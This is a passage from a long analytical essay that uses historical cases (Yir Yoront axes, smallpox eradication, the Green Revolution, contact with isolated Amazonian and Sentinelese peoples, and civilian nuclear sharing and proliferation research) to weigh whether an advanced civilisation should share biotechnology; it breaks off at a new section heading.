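The Australian anthropologist John Taylor went to check, and *Goods and Gods* describes the fieldwork he began in 1968 at Edward River, a mission settlement where some of the Yir Yoront and their neighbours had gone to live. Adults and children could still recite their clans' main totems. People still treated the bush as a landscape full of supernatural powers, and women still borrowed axes from the men who owned them.

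The people at Edward River had adapted their myths to account for the newcomers. They added a few sentences to an old story about a burning hut, in which the people who jumped out first, unburnt, became white. In another myth, which Taylor recorded in 1969, God tries to teach the ancestors to read. They find it too hard, so God takes back the books, pencils and guns, and leaves them their spears.

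Taylor thinks Sharp mistook a temporary worry about getting a regular supply of European goods for the start of a collapse. The settlement did lose its large initiation ceremonies, last held in 1946, and by 1988 it suffered from alcohol abuse, violence and neglect of children. Taylor does not try to trace the causes of these problems, and it would be hard to blame the axes after half a century of mission and government control. Most of the other Yir Yoront had moved to a different settlement, so Taylor's findings may not hold for all of them. But the findings are good evidence that an anthropologist who knew a people well could be badly wrong about how a new tool would affect them.

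### The smallpox vaccine

Smallpox eradication is probably the clearest success. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign, the disease infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and experts. Local health workers did most of the work. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977 and recovered.

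Historians have little doubt that vaccination eradicated smallpox. The disease has no animal host, and it disappeared from one region after another as teams found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. Donor countries benefited too, because they could stop vaccinating their own populations.

The campaign also transferred know-how. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who led it, reported that by 1973 developing countries were making more than 80% of the vaccine themselves. This did not lead to a wave of new diseases, but the know-how was very limited by modern standards, since growing a vaccine virus on the skin of a calf takes far less knowledge than designing a new germ.

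The historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators breaking into homes and vaccinating people by force during the campaign's final years in South Asia. Refusing a vaccine during an outbreak endangers neighbours, so force may sometimes have been justifiable, but the villagers had not agreed to it.

The Soviet Union, one of the donors to the smallpox eradication campaign, was producing smallpox as a weapon while the campaign was under way, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication, so most people alive today have no protection against such a weapon. The campaign still did far more good than harm, because smallpox would otherwise have kept killing people every year.

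### New crops, new medicines and national income

In the 1960s plant breeders produced new varieties of wheat and rice that gave much larger harvests when farmers supplied enough water and fertiliser. Much of the breeding took place at research centres in Mexico and the Philippines, funded by the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. American officials supported the work partly because they feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism. In 1968 an American aid official coined the name "Green Revolution" to contrast it with a red, or communist, revolution.

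*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates the effects of the Green Revolution by comparing countries that grew different crops. Breeders improved wheat and rice early and some other crops much later, so how soon a country benefited depended largely on what its farmers already grew. The new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per head in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010 and the population 223 million larger.

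More food led to a smaller population, as the second number shows, because higher incomes reduced births by more than better food reduced deaths. People who opposed famine relief because it would only produce more mouths to feed seem to have been wrong in this case. The estimate also gives a real example of how much income a ten-year delay can cost, though it doesn't count lives lost.

The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise, and some scholars doubt the usual story about particular countries. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argues that India was not on the edge of mass famine when the new wheat arrived, and that the wheat affected the food supply less than people claim. The new farming methods also used up groundwater and polluted rivers with fertiliser and pesticides. These harms reduce the benefit, but it would be hard to argue that they cancel it.

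From the 1940s, antibiotics, vaccines and the insecticide DDT spread quickly from rich countries to poor ones. Countries with more of the newly preventable diseases had more to gain, and Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, used this difference to estimate how longer lives affected incomes. They found that a 1% increase in life expectancy raised population by about 1.7 to 2%. Total national income rose much less than population, so they found no evidence that longer lives made people richer on average.

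Bloom, Canning and Fink (2014) replied that the countries with the worst health in 1940 might have grown more slowly afterwards because of it, which would hide the benefits of better health. When they allowed for this, the unfavourable result disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson answered that they still found no positive effect with several other methods. Cervellati and Sunde (2011) offered a way to reconcile some of the evidence. They found that longer lives raised income per head only in countries where families had already begun to have fewer children.

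An early industrial society might well be in the second group, so a civilisation that gives it biotechnology should perhaps expect rapid population growth and little extra income for the first generation. That is a reason to send better seeds with the vaccines. The vaccines would still be worth sending, because a child who survives has benefited whether or not average income rises.

### Keeping away on purpose

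A few governments choose not to contact isolated peoples, which is the closest real equivalent to Star Trek's Prime Directive. Brazil and Peru have policies of leaving such groups in the Amazon alone, and India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal.

People often call these groups "uncontacted", which is misleading. *first contact again again* (2011) quotes an anthropologist who objects that none of the listed tribes is uncontacted "in any straightforward sense of the term". The campaign group Survival International uses the word for peoples who have no *peaceful* contact with outsiders. Many of them know about outsiders from violent encounters or from what their grandparents told them.

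The Sentinelese have good reasons for distrust. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took six of them to the colonial capital at Port Blair. They all fell ill and the two adults died, so he sent the four children back with presents. On the neighbouring islands, the Great Andamanese declined from several thousand people to a few dozen after the British settled there. Indian officials later left gifts on North Sentinel, and in 1991 some islanders came out to take coconuts from them. India ended these visits later that decade.

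For decades, Brazil's government sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples and settle them. Survival International's *Defending tribes' right to remain uncontacted* (2015) blames these expeditions for the destruction of many tribes. In 1987, Brazil made avoiding contact its general policy.

### How many people die after contact?

Two studies measured the deaths. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) used censuses of Indigenous societies in Brazil. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collected accounts of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008.

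| What the studies measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Population some decades before peaceful contact, compared with population at contact (22 societies) | 5.5 times as large |
| Average further decline after contact (24 societies) | 43% |
| Average time from contact to the lowest population | 8.6 years |
| Average death rate in an epidemic (117 epidemics) | 25% in a year |
| Death rate in epidemics since 2000 (4 epidemics) | Under 5% |
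| Deaths in two Ache groups in Paraguay that had continuous medical care | 1 of 60 people |

In the first row, most of the measured decline happened before peaceful contact, presumably because disease and violence had already reached these societies. Avoiding official contact therefore does not guarantee a people's safety.

Most of the surviving societies then recovered quickly, growing by about 4% a year. Even at that rate, a people that had lost 80% of its members would need about 41 years to regain its former size. The censuses also leave out societies that died out. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the societies in Brazil have disappeared since Europeans began to colonise it.

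Medicine seems to greatly reduce deaths after contact, although the evidence is uneven. Walker and colleagues found that epidemics became less deadly over the twentieth century and the longer a society had been in contact. Hill was present soon after several first contacts, and concluded that round-the-clock treatment and extra food could reduce deaths almost to zero. But treatment has to continue. Missionaries gave the Yora people of Peru excellent care for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. The evidence on treatment comes from a few cases that one of the researchers knew well, and nobody assigned care at random.

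### Should governments make contact first?

In June 2015 Walker and Hill argued in a *Science* editorial that governments should stop trying to leave isolated tribes alone. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they reasoned that loggers, miners and drug smugglers are already entering these territories, so contact will happen sooner or later, and accidental contact is the deadliest kind. They wanted governments to plan contact by sending a team with doctors and interpreters, which would bring food and medicine and stay for at least a year. Hill added that people who had left isolation often told him they had stayed hidden because they feared outsiders would kill or enslave them. If fear kept them hidden, their isolation was not a free choice.

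Indigenous organisations across South America called the proposal "both dangerous and illegal" in a statement included in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. The Guajajara people of Brazil also reject it in The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns*. Walker and Hill called their plan "controlled" contact, while their opponents called it "forced". A government expedition to people who have deliberately stayed away would at least begin without their agreement.

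Several critics doubted that anyone could control such contact. Survival International's *Brazilian experts blast US academics' call* quotes specialists who say that control is never absolute, even when a team has everything it needs. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) warned that oil companies, loggers and governments would use a policy of contact to get at the land. Peru had already opened about a third of a reserve for isolated peoples, including the Yora, to gas extraction, even though its official policy was to leave them alone. Feather wanted governments to guard the land, improve health in the surrounding villages, and have emergency doctors ready if a tribe chose to make contact. In a letter published beside Feather's, the anthropologist John Bodley added that contact could leave tribes among the global poor.

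Walker and Hill are right that a reserve without guards protects nobody. But their proposal needs a government that will pay for doctors in a remote forest for years, and Walker and colleagues say a team may have to stay for decades. A government that cannot keep loggers out for that long is unlikely to keep a clinic running either. The evidence shows that very careful contact can be safe, but gives much less reason to expect the same of an ordinary government programme. Both sides could support vaccinating neighbouring communities and keeping medical teams ready, because isolated people sometimes come out of the forest on their own initiative.

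It can also be hard to tell what an isolated people wants. Michaud describes the Mashco Piro in Peru, some of whom stood on a riverbank and sought goods from passing boats. Others shot arrows, and a raid on a village killed two people. Meanwhile, tour operators were selling "human safaris" to see the tribe. The Peruvian government decided to train local people to keep away, and to make contact only if the tribe showed it was willing to talk. This policy respects self-determination as far as anybody can, but members of a tribe may want different things.

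The dispute continued in 2025. In March the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its first judgment on peoples living in voluntary isolation, and found that Ecuador had failed to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. In September a government commission in Peru voted against creating a large new reserve near the Brazilian border. In an October report, Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and warned that half could disappear within ten years. Survival is a campaign group and its forecast is uncertain, but it lists similar threats to those Walker and Hill gave, mainly logging, mining and farming.

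North Sentinel is easier to protect because it is an island with little that companies want, but outsiders still land there. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. In March 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had gone ashore and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. He apparently met nobody, but a visitor could bring influenza, which would be far more dangerous to the islanders than the items he left.

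### What can these cases predict?

The successes show that contact does not always end in disaster, but not how often it does, because nobody has drawn a representative sample. Writers choose cases that make good stories, so a village that received a better plough and carried on much as before rarely gets into a book. For example, Sharp's prediction of collapse became a classic, while Taylor's discovery that the collapse had not happened is much less well known.

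Other examples would give a different impression. Michaud points out that Europe took its major religions from the Middle East, and that much of Western civilisation came from outside. Japan imported Western industry in the late nineteenth century and became rich and powerful, but it then conquered some of its neighbours. In 1921 a British mission began training Japanese naval airmen, and twenty years later Japanese naval aircraft sank two of Britain's largest warships. People could cite Japan to argue for or against sharing.

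The historical cases also cannot show which causes mattered most. In the Americas, disease probably killed more people than weapons did, and it was not a shared technology. Conquerors also took land and labour. The smallpox vaccine and the new seeds came mostly without settlers, which may explain their much better results. But they also went to recipients with their own governments, doctors and scientists, who could adapt what they received and sometimes refuse it.

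The Canadian anthropologist Kathryn Denning and other scholars question whether such episodes can predict contact with another civilisation at all. People who cite them often simplify the history, for example by saying that a few hundred Spaniards with guns and horses overthrew the Aztec Empire and leaving out the many thousands of Indigenous allies who fought beside them. The societies involved were also all human, so they could catch each other's diseases, wanted the same land and could learn each other's languages within a few years, none of which is necessarily true of aliens.

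The historian of astronomy Steven Dick argues that conquest is a particularly poor comparison for contact by radio, which brings information but no soldiers or germs. He prefers examples such as medieval Europe's recovery of Greek science through Arabic translations. Europeans benefited greatly from that knowledge, and the Greeks who produced it had been dead for more than a thousand years. But Greek geometry and medicine gave nobody the power to destroy a city, so the example is weak evidence about the effects of a message explaining how to make a plague.

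Nearly all of these cases have the same limitation as evidence on whether to share biotechnology. A musket kills one person at a time, and even the worst of these wars left survivors who could rebuild. They are therefore better evidence of how a transfer changes power, trade and daily life than of the small chance that it kills everyone.

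## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology spread the bomb?

Nuclear energy is the closest historical parallel to the biotechnology case. People can use much the same knowledge to generate electricity or to build bombs, and since the 1950s governments have shared it with countries that lacked it, on condition that they use it only for peaceful purposes. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and nine have nuclear weapons. Scholars still disagree about whether the sharing helped to cause any of the weapons programmes, partly because so few countries have started one.

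### Why do power stations and bombs need the same equipment?

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making this material is by far the hardest step towards a bomb, according to Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008). A country can take that step with equipment it acquired to produce electricity.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power stations need fuel with about 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage in many small steps, usually by spinning uranium gas at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges.

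A country that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To make fuel that is 4% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. Removing about 167 more leaves 7 atoms of uranium-235 and one other, which is nearly pure enough for a bomb. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but making the fuel is still most of the work.

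Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium. Some countries reprocess fuel to use the plutonium in power stations. Reactors that run on natural uranium use graphite or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow the neutrons down. They suit a bomb-maker especially well because the country does not have to master enrichment first.

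| What a supplier provides | Peaceful use | What it adds to a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Running reactors safely | People who can handle nuclear materials |
| Research reactor | Experiments, medical isotopes | Practice, and in some designs useful amounts of plutonium |
| Power reactor | Electricity | Plutonium, but only inside spent fuel |
| Enrichment plant | Reactor fuel | The means to make highly enriched uranium |
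| Reprocessing plant | Recycled fuel | Separated plutonium |

Many smaller parts are dual-use as well. Hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine that needs a very precise electronic switch, and the same switch can detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq was under an embargo that exempted medical equipment. It bought several of these machines and ordered 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany approved the machines, but Fuhrmann reports that the switches never arrived.

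### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

In March 1946, less than a year after the United States dropped the first atomic bombs, a committee advising the State Department produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report concluded that atomic weapons and atomic power needed the same industry, and that inspectors alone could not police that industry if national governments controlled it. It proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and license countries to do only safer work. If a government then seized a plant, other countries would know that it intended to build weapons.

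President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea to the United Nations in June, and Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union insisted that the Americans destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Each government was asking the other to rely on a promise about the future, which is the commitment problem again. By the end of the year, the Baruch Plan had effectively failed.

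A 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, in a speech to the United Nations known as "Atoms for Peace". Under his plan, the nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity.

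The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and became mainly an inspector and adviser. It never became the large store of uranium that Eisenhower had described. Governments shared most nuclear technology through agreements with one another. Suppliers gave research reactors to friendly countries and to others they hoped to win over, and trained large numbers of foreign scientists. Some of this sharing now looks careless. For instance, the United States sent Iran a research reactor in the 1960s and supplied about 6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as fuel.

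### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this practice into a bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967. They promise not to give anybody nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, Article 4 recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing. A member can leave on three months' notice.

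People often credit this bargain with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states below ten. Newer research discussed on H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), an online forum for historians, suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against proliferation for selfish reasons, so some of the credit may belong to pressure from the superpowers rather than to the promises in the treaty.

Under the treaty's safeguards, inspectors check a country's records against their own measurements, and put seals and cameras on the places where it keeps nuclear material. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, is enough for a basic bomb. At a power station, inspectors can account for the material fairly easily, because the fuel comes in large bundles that they can count. At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is dissolved in liquid and has to be measured.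 If a plant separated 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors could measure that only to within 1%, they might not notice the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's most obvious weakness is that a country can learn everything it needs to build a bomb as a member and then leave. The Soviet Union began training North Korean scientists in the late 1950s and completed a research reactor in North Korea in 1965. North Korea used this experience to build a larger reactor in the 1980s. It joined the treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

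### India's "peaceful" explosion

India never joined the treaty. In the 1950s Canada agreed to build it a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers secured no right to inspect. India also built a reprocessing plant with chemical equipment from America and Europe, and the United States trained some of the staff. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called this a peaceful explosion, of the kind engineers might use to dig canals. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

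Foreign help plainly contributed to that explosion, but it is less clear what would have happened without it. India had a strong motive to build a bomb, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. India could probably have built a similar reactor by itself eventually, but that would have taken longer.

The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on rules for nuclear trade. During the 1970s the United States also opposed sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and either stopped them or had safeguards added. From 1978 it would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

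Governments have sometimes set these rules aside for a strategic partner. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell reactor parts and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. Fuhrmann attributes the deal to the American wish for a counterweight to China. Countries that had given up the option of weapons in exchange for nuclear trade had reason to question what they had gained.

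### The evidence that peaceful help spreads weapons

India is only one case, and another country might have used the same help just to build power stations. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

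He gives two reasons. Peaceful help supplies skills and equipment that make a bomb easier to build, and it makes the attempt more tempting, because a country that has come most of the way may want to go further. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said in 1954 that once he saw how to build a bomb, it was clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing". South African officials said that their weapons programme came out of a "technological can-do mentality", which American help had encouraged.

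In his dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, Fuhrmann counted, for every country and year, the agreements that had so far entitled the country to nuclear help. He then estimated how this count related to the risk of starting a weapons programme, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government, trade and treaty membership. Each extra agreement was associated with an 11% higher risk. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it started a weapons programme according to his data. Fuhrmann says that the eight additional agreements raised its risk by 88%, but the increases compound in his type of model, which would make the rise about 130%.

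The number of agreements is a crude measure of help. By 2000 Luxembourg had benefited from 63 agreements and India from only 39, and an agreement to exchange a few scientists counts the same as one to build a reactor. The total is still informative, because knowledge accumulates and nobody can take it back. But it is hard to tell from an 11% average which kinds of help a supplier should worry about.

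Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* examines the effects of a much narrower kind of help, sensitive assistance such as bomb designs and enrichment plants. Twelve countries first received it between 1958 and 1997. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea followed. Others, such as Japan, Brazil and Egypt, did not build any.

Kroenig compared 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. With other influences held constant, a country that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as one that had not. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, recipients were still more than four times as likely to acquire it. He also matched recipients with similar countries that had received no such help, and found an even larger effect.

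This kind of help can matter a great deal because a proven design saves years of experiments, and visiting experts can pass on skills that nobody has written down. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. Iraq, which got much less help, tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991, spent billions of dollars and never built a bomb.

The size of Kroenig's effect is still very uncertain, because it depends on three countries. He reports that the result remains statistically significant if he leaves out any one of them, but not if he leaves out two. Industry seems to matter more than foreign help. Countries that produced enough steel and electricity were about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb as similar countries that didn't.

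One of the IAEA's main jobs is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but another is to give countries technical help, for example with mining uranium or using radiation in hospitals. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help related to making or handling nuclear fuel were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The projects are usually small, so the help may partly reflect what a government was already interested in.

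### Did the help come first, or the wish for a bomb?

A government that wants nuclear weapons has a reason to ask for help with civilian nuclear technology. It will sign many agreements and later start a weapons programme, even if the agreements did not influence its decision. Sweden designed its first nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly so it could later produce plutonium for weapons. French officials likewise chose a type of power reactor that would make good bomb material.

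Fuhrmann's own dissertation found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian help, and that countries which had legally renounced them were less likely to. He says his results hold up when he allows for this. But statistical tests can only use the date when a weapons programme visibly began, and a few ministers may have wanted one for years before that. If so, some of the 11% reflects their wishes rather than the effect of the help. A supplier would still have reason to refuse such a government, because the help could let it build a bomb sooner.

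Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as his article, along with his reply. Kroenig's earlier results had pointed to a very different conclusion from Fuhrmann's. Besides testing the effect of sensitive assistance, Kroenig had found that countries that had ever received help building a research or power reactor seemed, if anything, *less* likely to acquire the bomb. He suggested that the treaty bargain might be working, with governments giving up weapons in exchange for energy.

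Fuhrmann thinks this result may come from the way Kroenig measured reactor help. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received any, so a country with one small research reactor counts the same as one that has cooperated with six suppliers for thirty years. This is a fair criticism, but Fuhrmann's count has the Luxembourg problem. Both agree that help with enrichment and reprocessing is dangerous, and they disagree mainly about milder kinds of help.

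### The evidence that energy programmes restrain their owners

The strongest case against Fuhrmann comes from the American political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes building one politically harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

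Miller counts 28 countries that built, inherited or began building power reactors and did not pursue nuclear weapons. Seventeen countries have pursued weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Only five of these began an energy programme before they pursued weapons, and of those five only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Scholars are not sure that Argentina wanted a bomb.

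He then compared how often countries with and without energy programmes started to pursue weapons between 1954 and 2000. The numbers of programmes in this table follow from the rates he gives.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
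| One running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The rate more than doubles across the last two rows, which seems to support Fuhrmann, but the higher rate comes from only four weapons programmes. One of them, Iran's, began while war had halted work on the country's reactor. Countries with reactors also tend to have more industry. Once Miller allowed for industry and wealth, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher with a reactor running or under construction, a difference far from statistically significant. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect was negative.

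Such small numbers can't show that energy programmes are harmless. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power to detect an effect, and a 40% increase would matter if it were real. But given these numbers, the old fear that a country with power stations will sooner or later build a bomb is probably wrong.

He also checked whether countries that wanted a bomb were more likely to succeed if they had an energy programme. Four of the nine with a programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes this to five of ten and two of seven. With other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, the advantage mostly disappears or reverses.

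Miller's first explanation is that an energy programme attracts attention. Its large buildings, foreign contractors and inspectors give spies more to observe. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments when the country had an energy programme, and in 52% when it did not. But they were hardly more accurate about countries with energy programmes, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes more often, in 48% of assessments compared with 15%. Even an overestimate is unwelcome to a government that hopes to build a bomb unnoticed.

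The second explanation is that many countries with nuclear power depend on others for fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel for the most common type of power reactor. A country that buys its fuel abroad could lose much of its electricity if it started a weapons programme. American officials saw this advantage as early as 1957, when they predicted that leading the world in peaceful nuclear technology would help them get safeguards accepted.

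Sweden, for example, designed its nuclear energy programme to make a bomb possible, but the programme ended up making one very inconvenient to build. By the early 1960s Sweden's reactors contained American heavy water, and its engineers had worked out that it would be cheaper to switch to reactors that used American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. The United States kept the price of this uranium low partly to encourage such switches.

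Taiwan and South Korea both had nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s and gave them up under American pressure. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Both countries also stood to lose the American military protection they relied on.

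These restraints failed in France, South Africa, India and Pakistan, which acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The last three used their energy programmes to justify building the plants that made their bomb material. Dependence on a supplier restrains a country only if the country believes the supplier will stop supplying. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whether or not they gave up the bomb.

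### Can Fuhrmann and Miller both be right?

Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings can largely be reconciled, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind. Miller looked only at power reactors and left out research reactors, because he wanted to study energy programmes rather than nuclear help in general. He notes that more than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power without ever starting to build a power station.

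This choice limits what his results can show about sharing. Miller counts China and Israel as countries that got the bomb without an energy programme, although the Soviet Union had helped China and France had helped Israel. A study of whether foreign help spreads weapons would count both as having received it. He counts India as having had an energy programme, but the plutonium in its first device came from a research reactor, a kind of help he leaves out.

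Miller suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Small projects pass on knowledge, but losing them would hurt a country far less than losing the fuel for its power stations. If he is right, a giver might run less risk by supplying a whole power station than by training a few dozen physicists and leaving them with little to do.

### Would more nuclear states mean more peace?

All of these scholars treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known American theorists of international politics, disagreed. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that wars usually start because somebody expects to win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make this very hard to expect. Even a small arsenal deters attack if a few bombs might survive a first strike, because no conquest is worth losing several cities. Waltz therefore thought that both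 weak, threatened countries and their enemies would behave more cautiously once those countries had the bomb. He wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that each new owner and its neighbours had time to adjust.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that military organisations control nuclear weapons, and that their routines, rivalries and blind spots mean a state does not act as a single rational decision-maker. Officers may favour attacking an enemy before it gets stronger, or neglect to protect their own weapons from attack. Mistakes and routines can also create danger in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and the US Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from California because the launch was already scheduled. Sagan expected new nuclear states to have similar problems, often with less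 money, weaker civilian control and an enemy next door.

Sagan and Waltz both found support for their views in India and Pakistan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the following year Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and began a war near the town of Kargil. Sagan saw a nuclear state taking a reckless risk, while Waltz pointed out that the fighting stayed small, as he would have predicted.

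The period before a country has a working arsenal may be the most dangerous. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that weapons programmes are associated with more armed conflict, because rivals have a reason to settle their quarrels by force before the bomb is ready. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes. Quite a few hit programmes that were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. A country can therefore be attacked over technology that it received legally and has not misused. Although Waltz could answer that these dangers are temporary, they recur with each new nuclear state.

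No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which slightly supports Waltz. But the record is short and is also consistent with a small yearly risk of disaster. His argument also depends on knowing who attacked. A missile has a visible launch site, but a new disease might look natural for weeks and never be traced to its maker. His reasoning may therefore not apply to biotechnology, even if it holds for nuclear weapons.

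### How well have safeguards worked?

No country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has tested one while still a member. This is a better record than many people expected in the 1960s. According to data Miller cites, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons. They could probably build a bomb fairly quickly if they chose to, so sharing the technology has left many countries close to having one.

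Inspectors have done best at declared sites. After 1981 Iraq, a treaty member, pursued enrichment at undeclared sites, and it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. In 1983 the CIA had wrongly judged that an Iraqi bomb would depend on getting a large foreign reactor. Since the war, the IAEA has asked countries for the right to look beyond their declared sites, and many have agreed. But a moderately skilled country can build centrifuges in secret without an energy programme, so refusing to sell it a power station would not remove that danger.

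Researchers disagree about whether suppliers should demand more. Under what American officials call the "gold standard", a recipient publicly gives up enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for nuclear trade. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, finds that the United States has been far from consistent in opposing enrichment and reprocessing plants, and argues that sticking to the gold standard might improve the situation. Miller advises against insisting on it, because customers can go to suppliers with looser terms. Of 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, American companies had sold only four, and Russia had become the leading exporter.

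Saudi Arabia is the most debated case. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, publicised a letter from nonproliferation experts who favour American nuclear cooperation with the kingdom because they think American conditions and controls would hinder any Saudi attempt to build a bomb. The same mechanism worked on Sweden and Taiwan, but it would be weaker now if Saudi Arabia could replace American fuel with another supplier's. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, reports that cooperation among the United States, Russia and China against proliferation has faltered.

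On this evidence, a supplier takes a real but fairly small risk if it provides reactors and fuel under inspection and keeps enrichment and reprocessing to itself, and a much larger one if it shares those means of making bomb material. Inspectors can concentrate on the large plants where a nuclear programme has to produce kilograms of a rare material. The giver in the biotechnology case would have trouble drawing a similar line, because a microbiologist can start with a sample too small to see and grow as much as she needs.

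## Can a technology be kept from others, by refusal or by force?

An advanced civilisation that cannot separate the safe part of biotechnology from the dangerous part may decide to share none of it. That protects people only while the less advanced civilisation has no other way to get the technology. Once it has another way, the refusal has only delayed the technology, and children whom it could have saved have died in the meantime. The advanced civilisation may then want to use force to lengthen the delay.

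### How does withheld technology get out?

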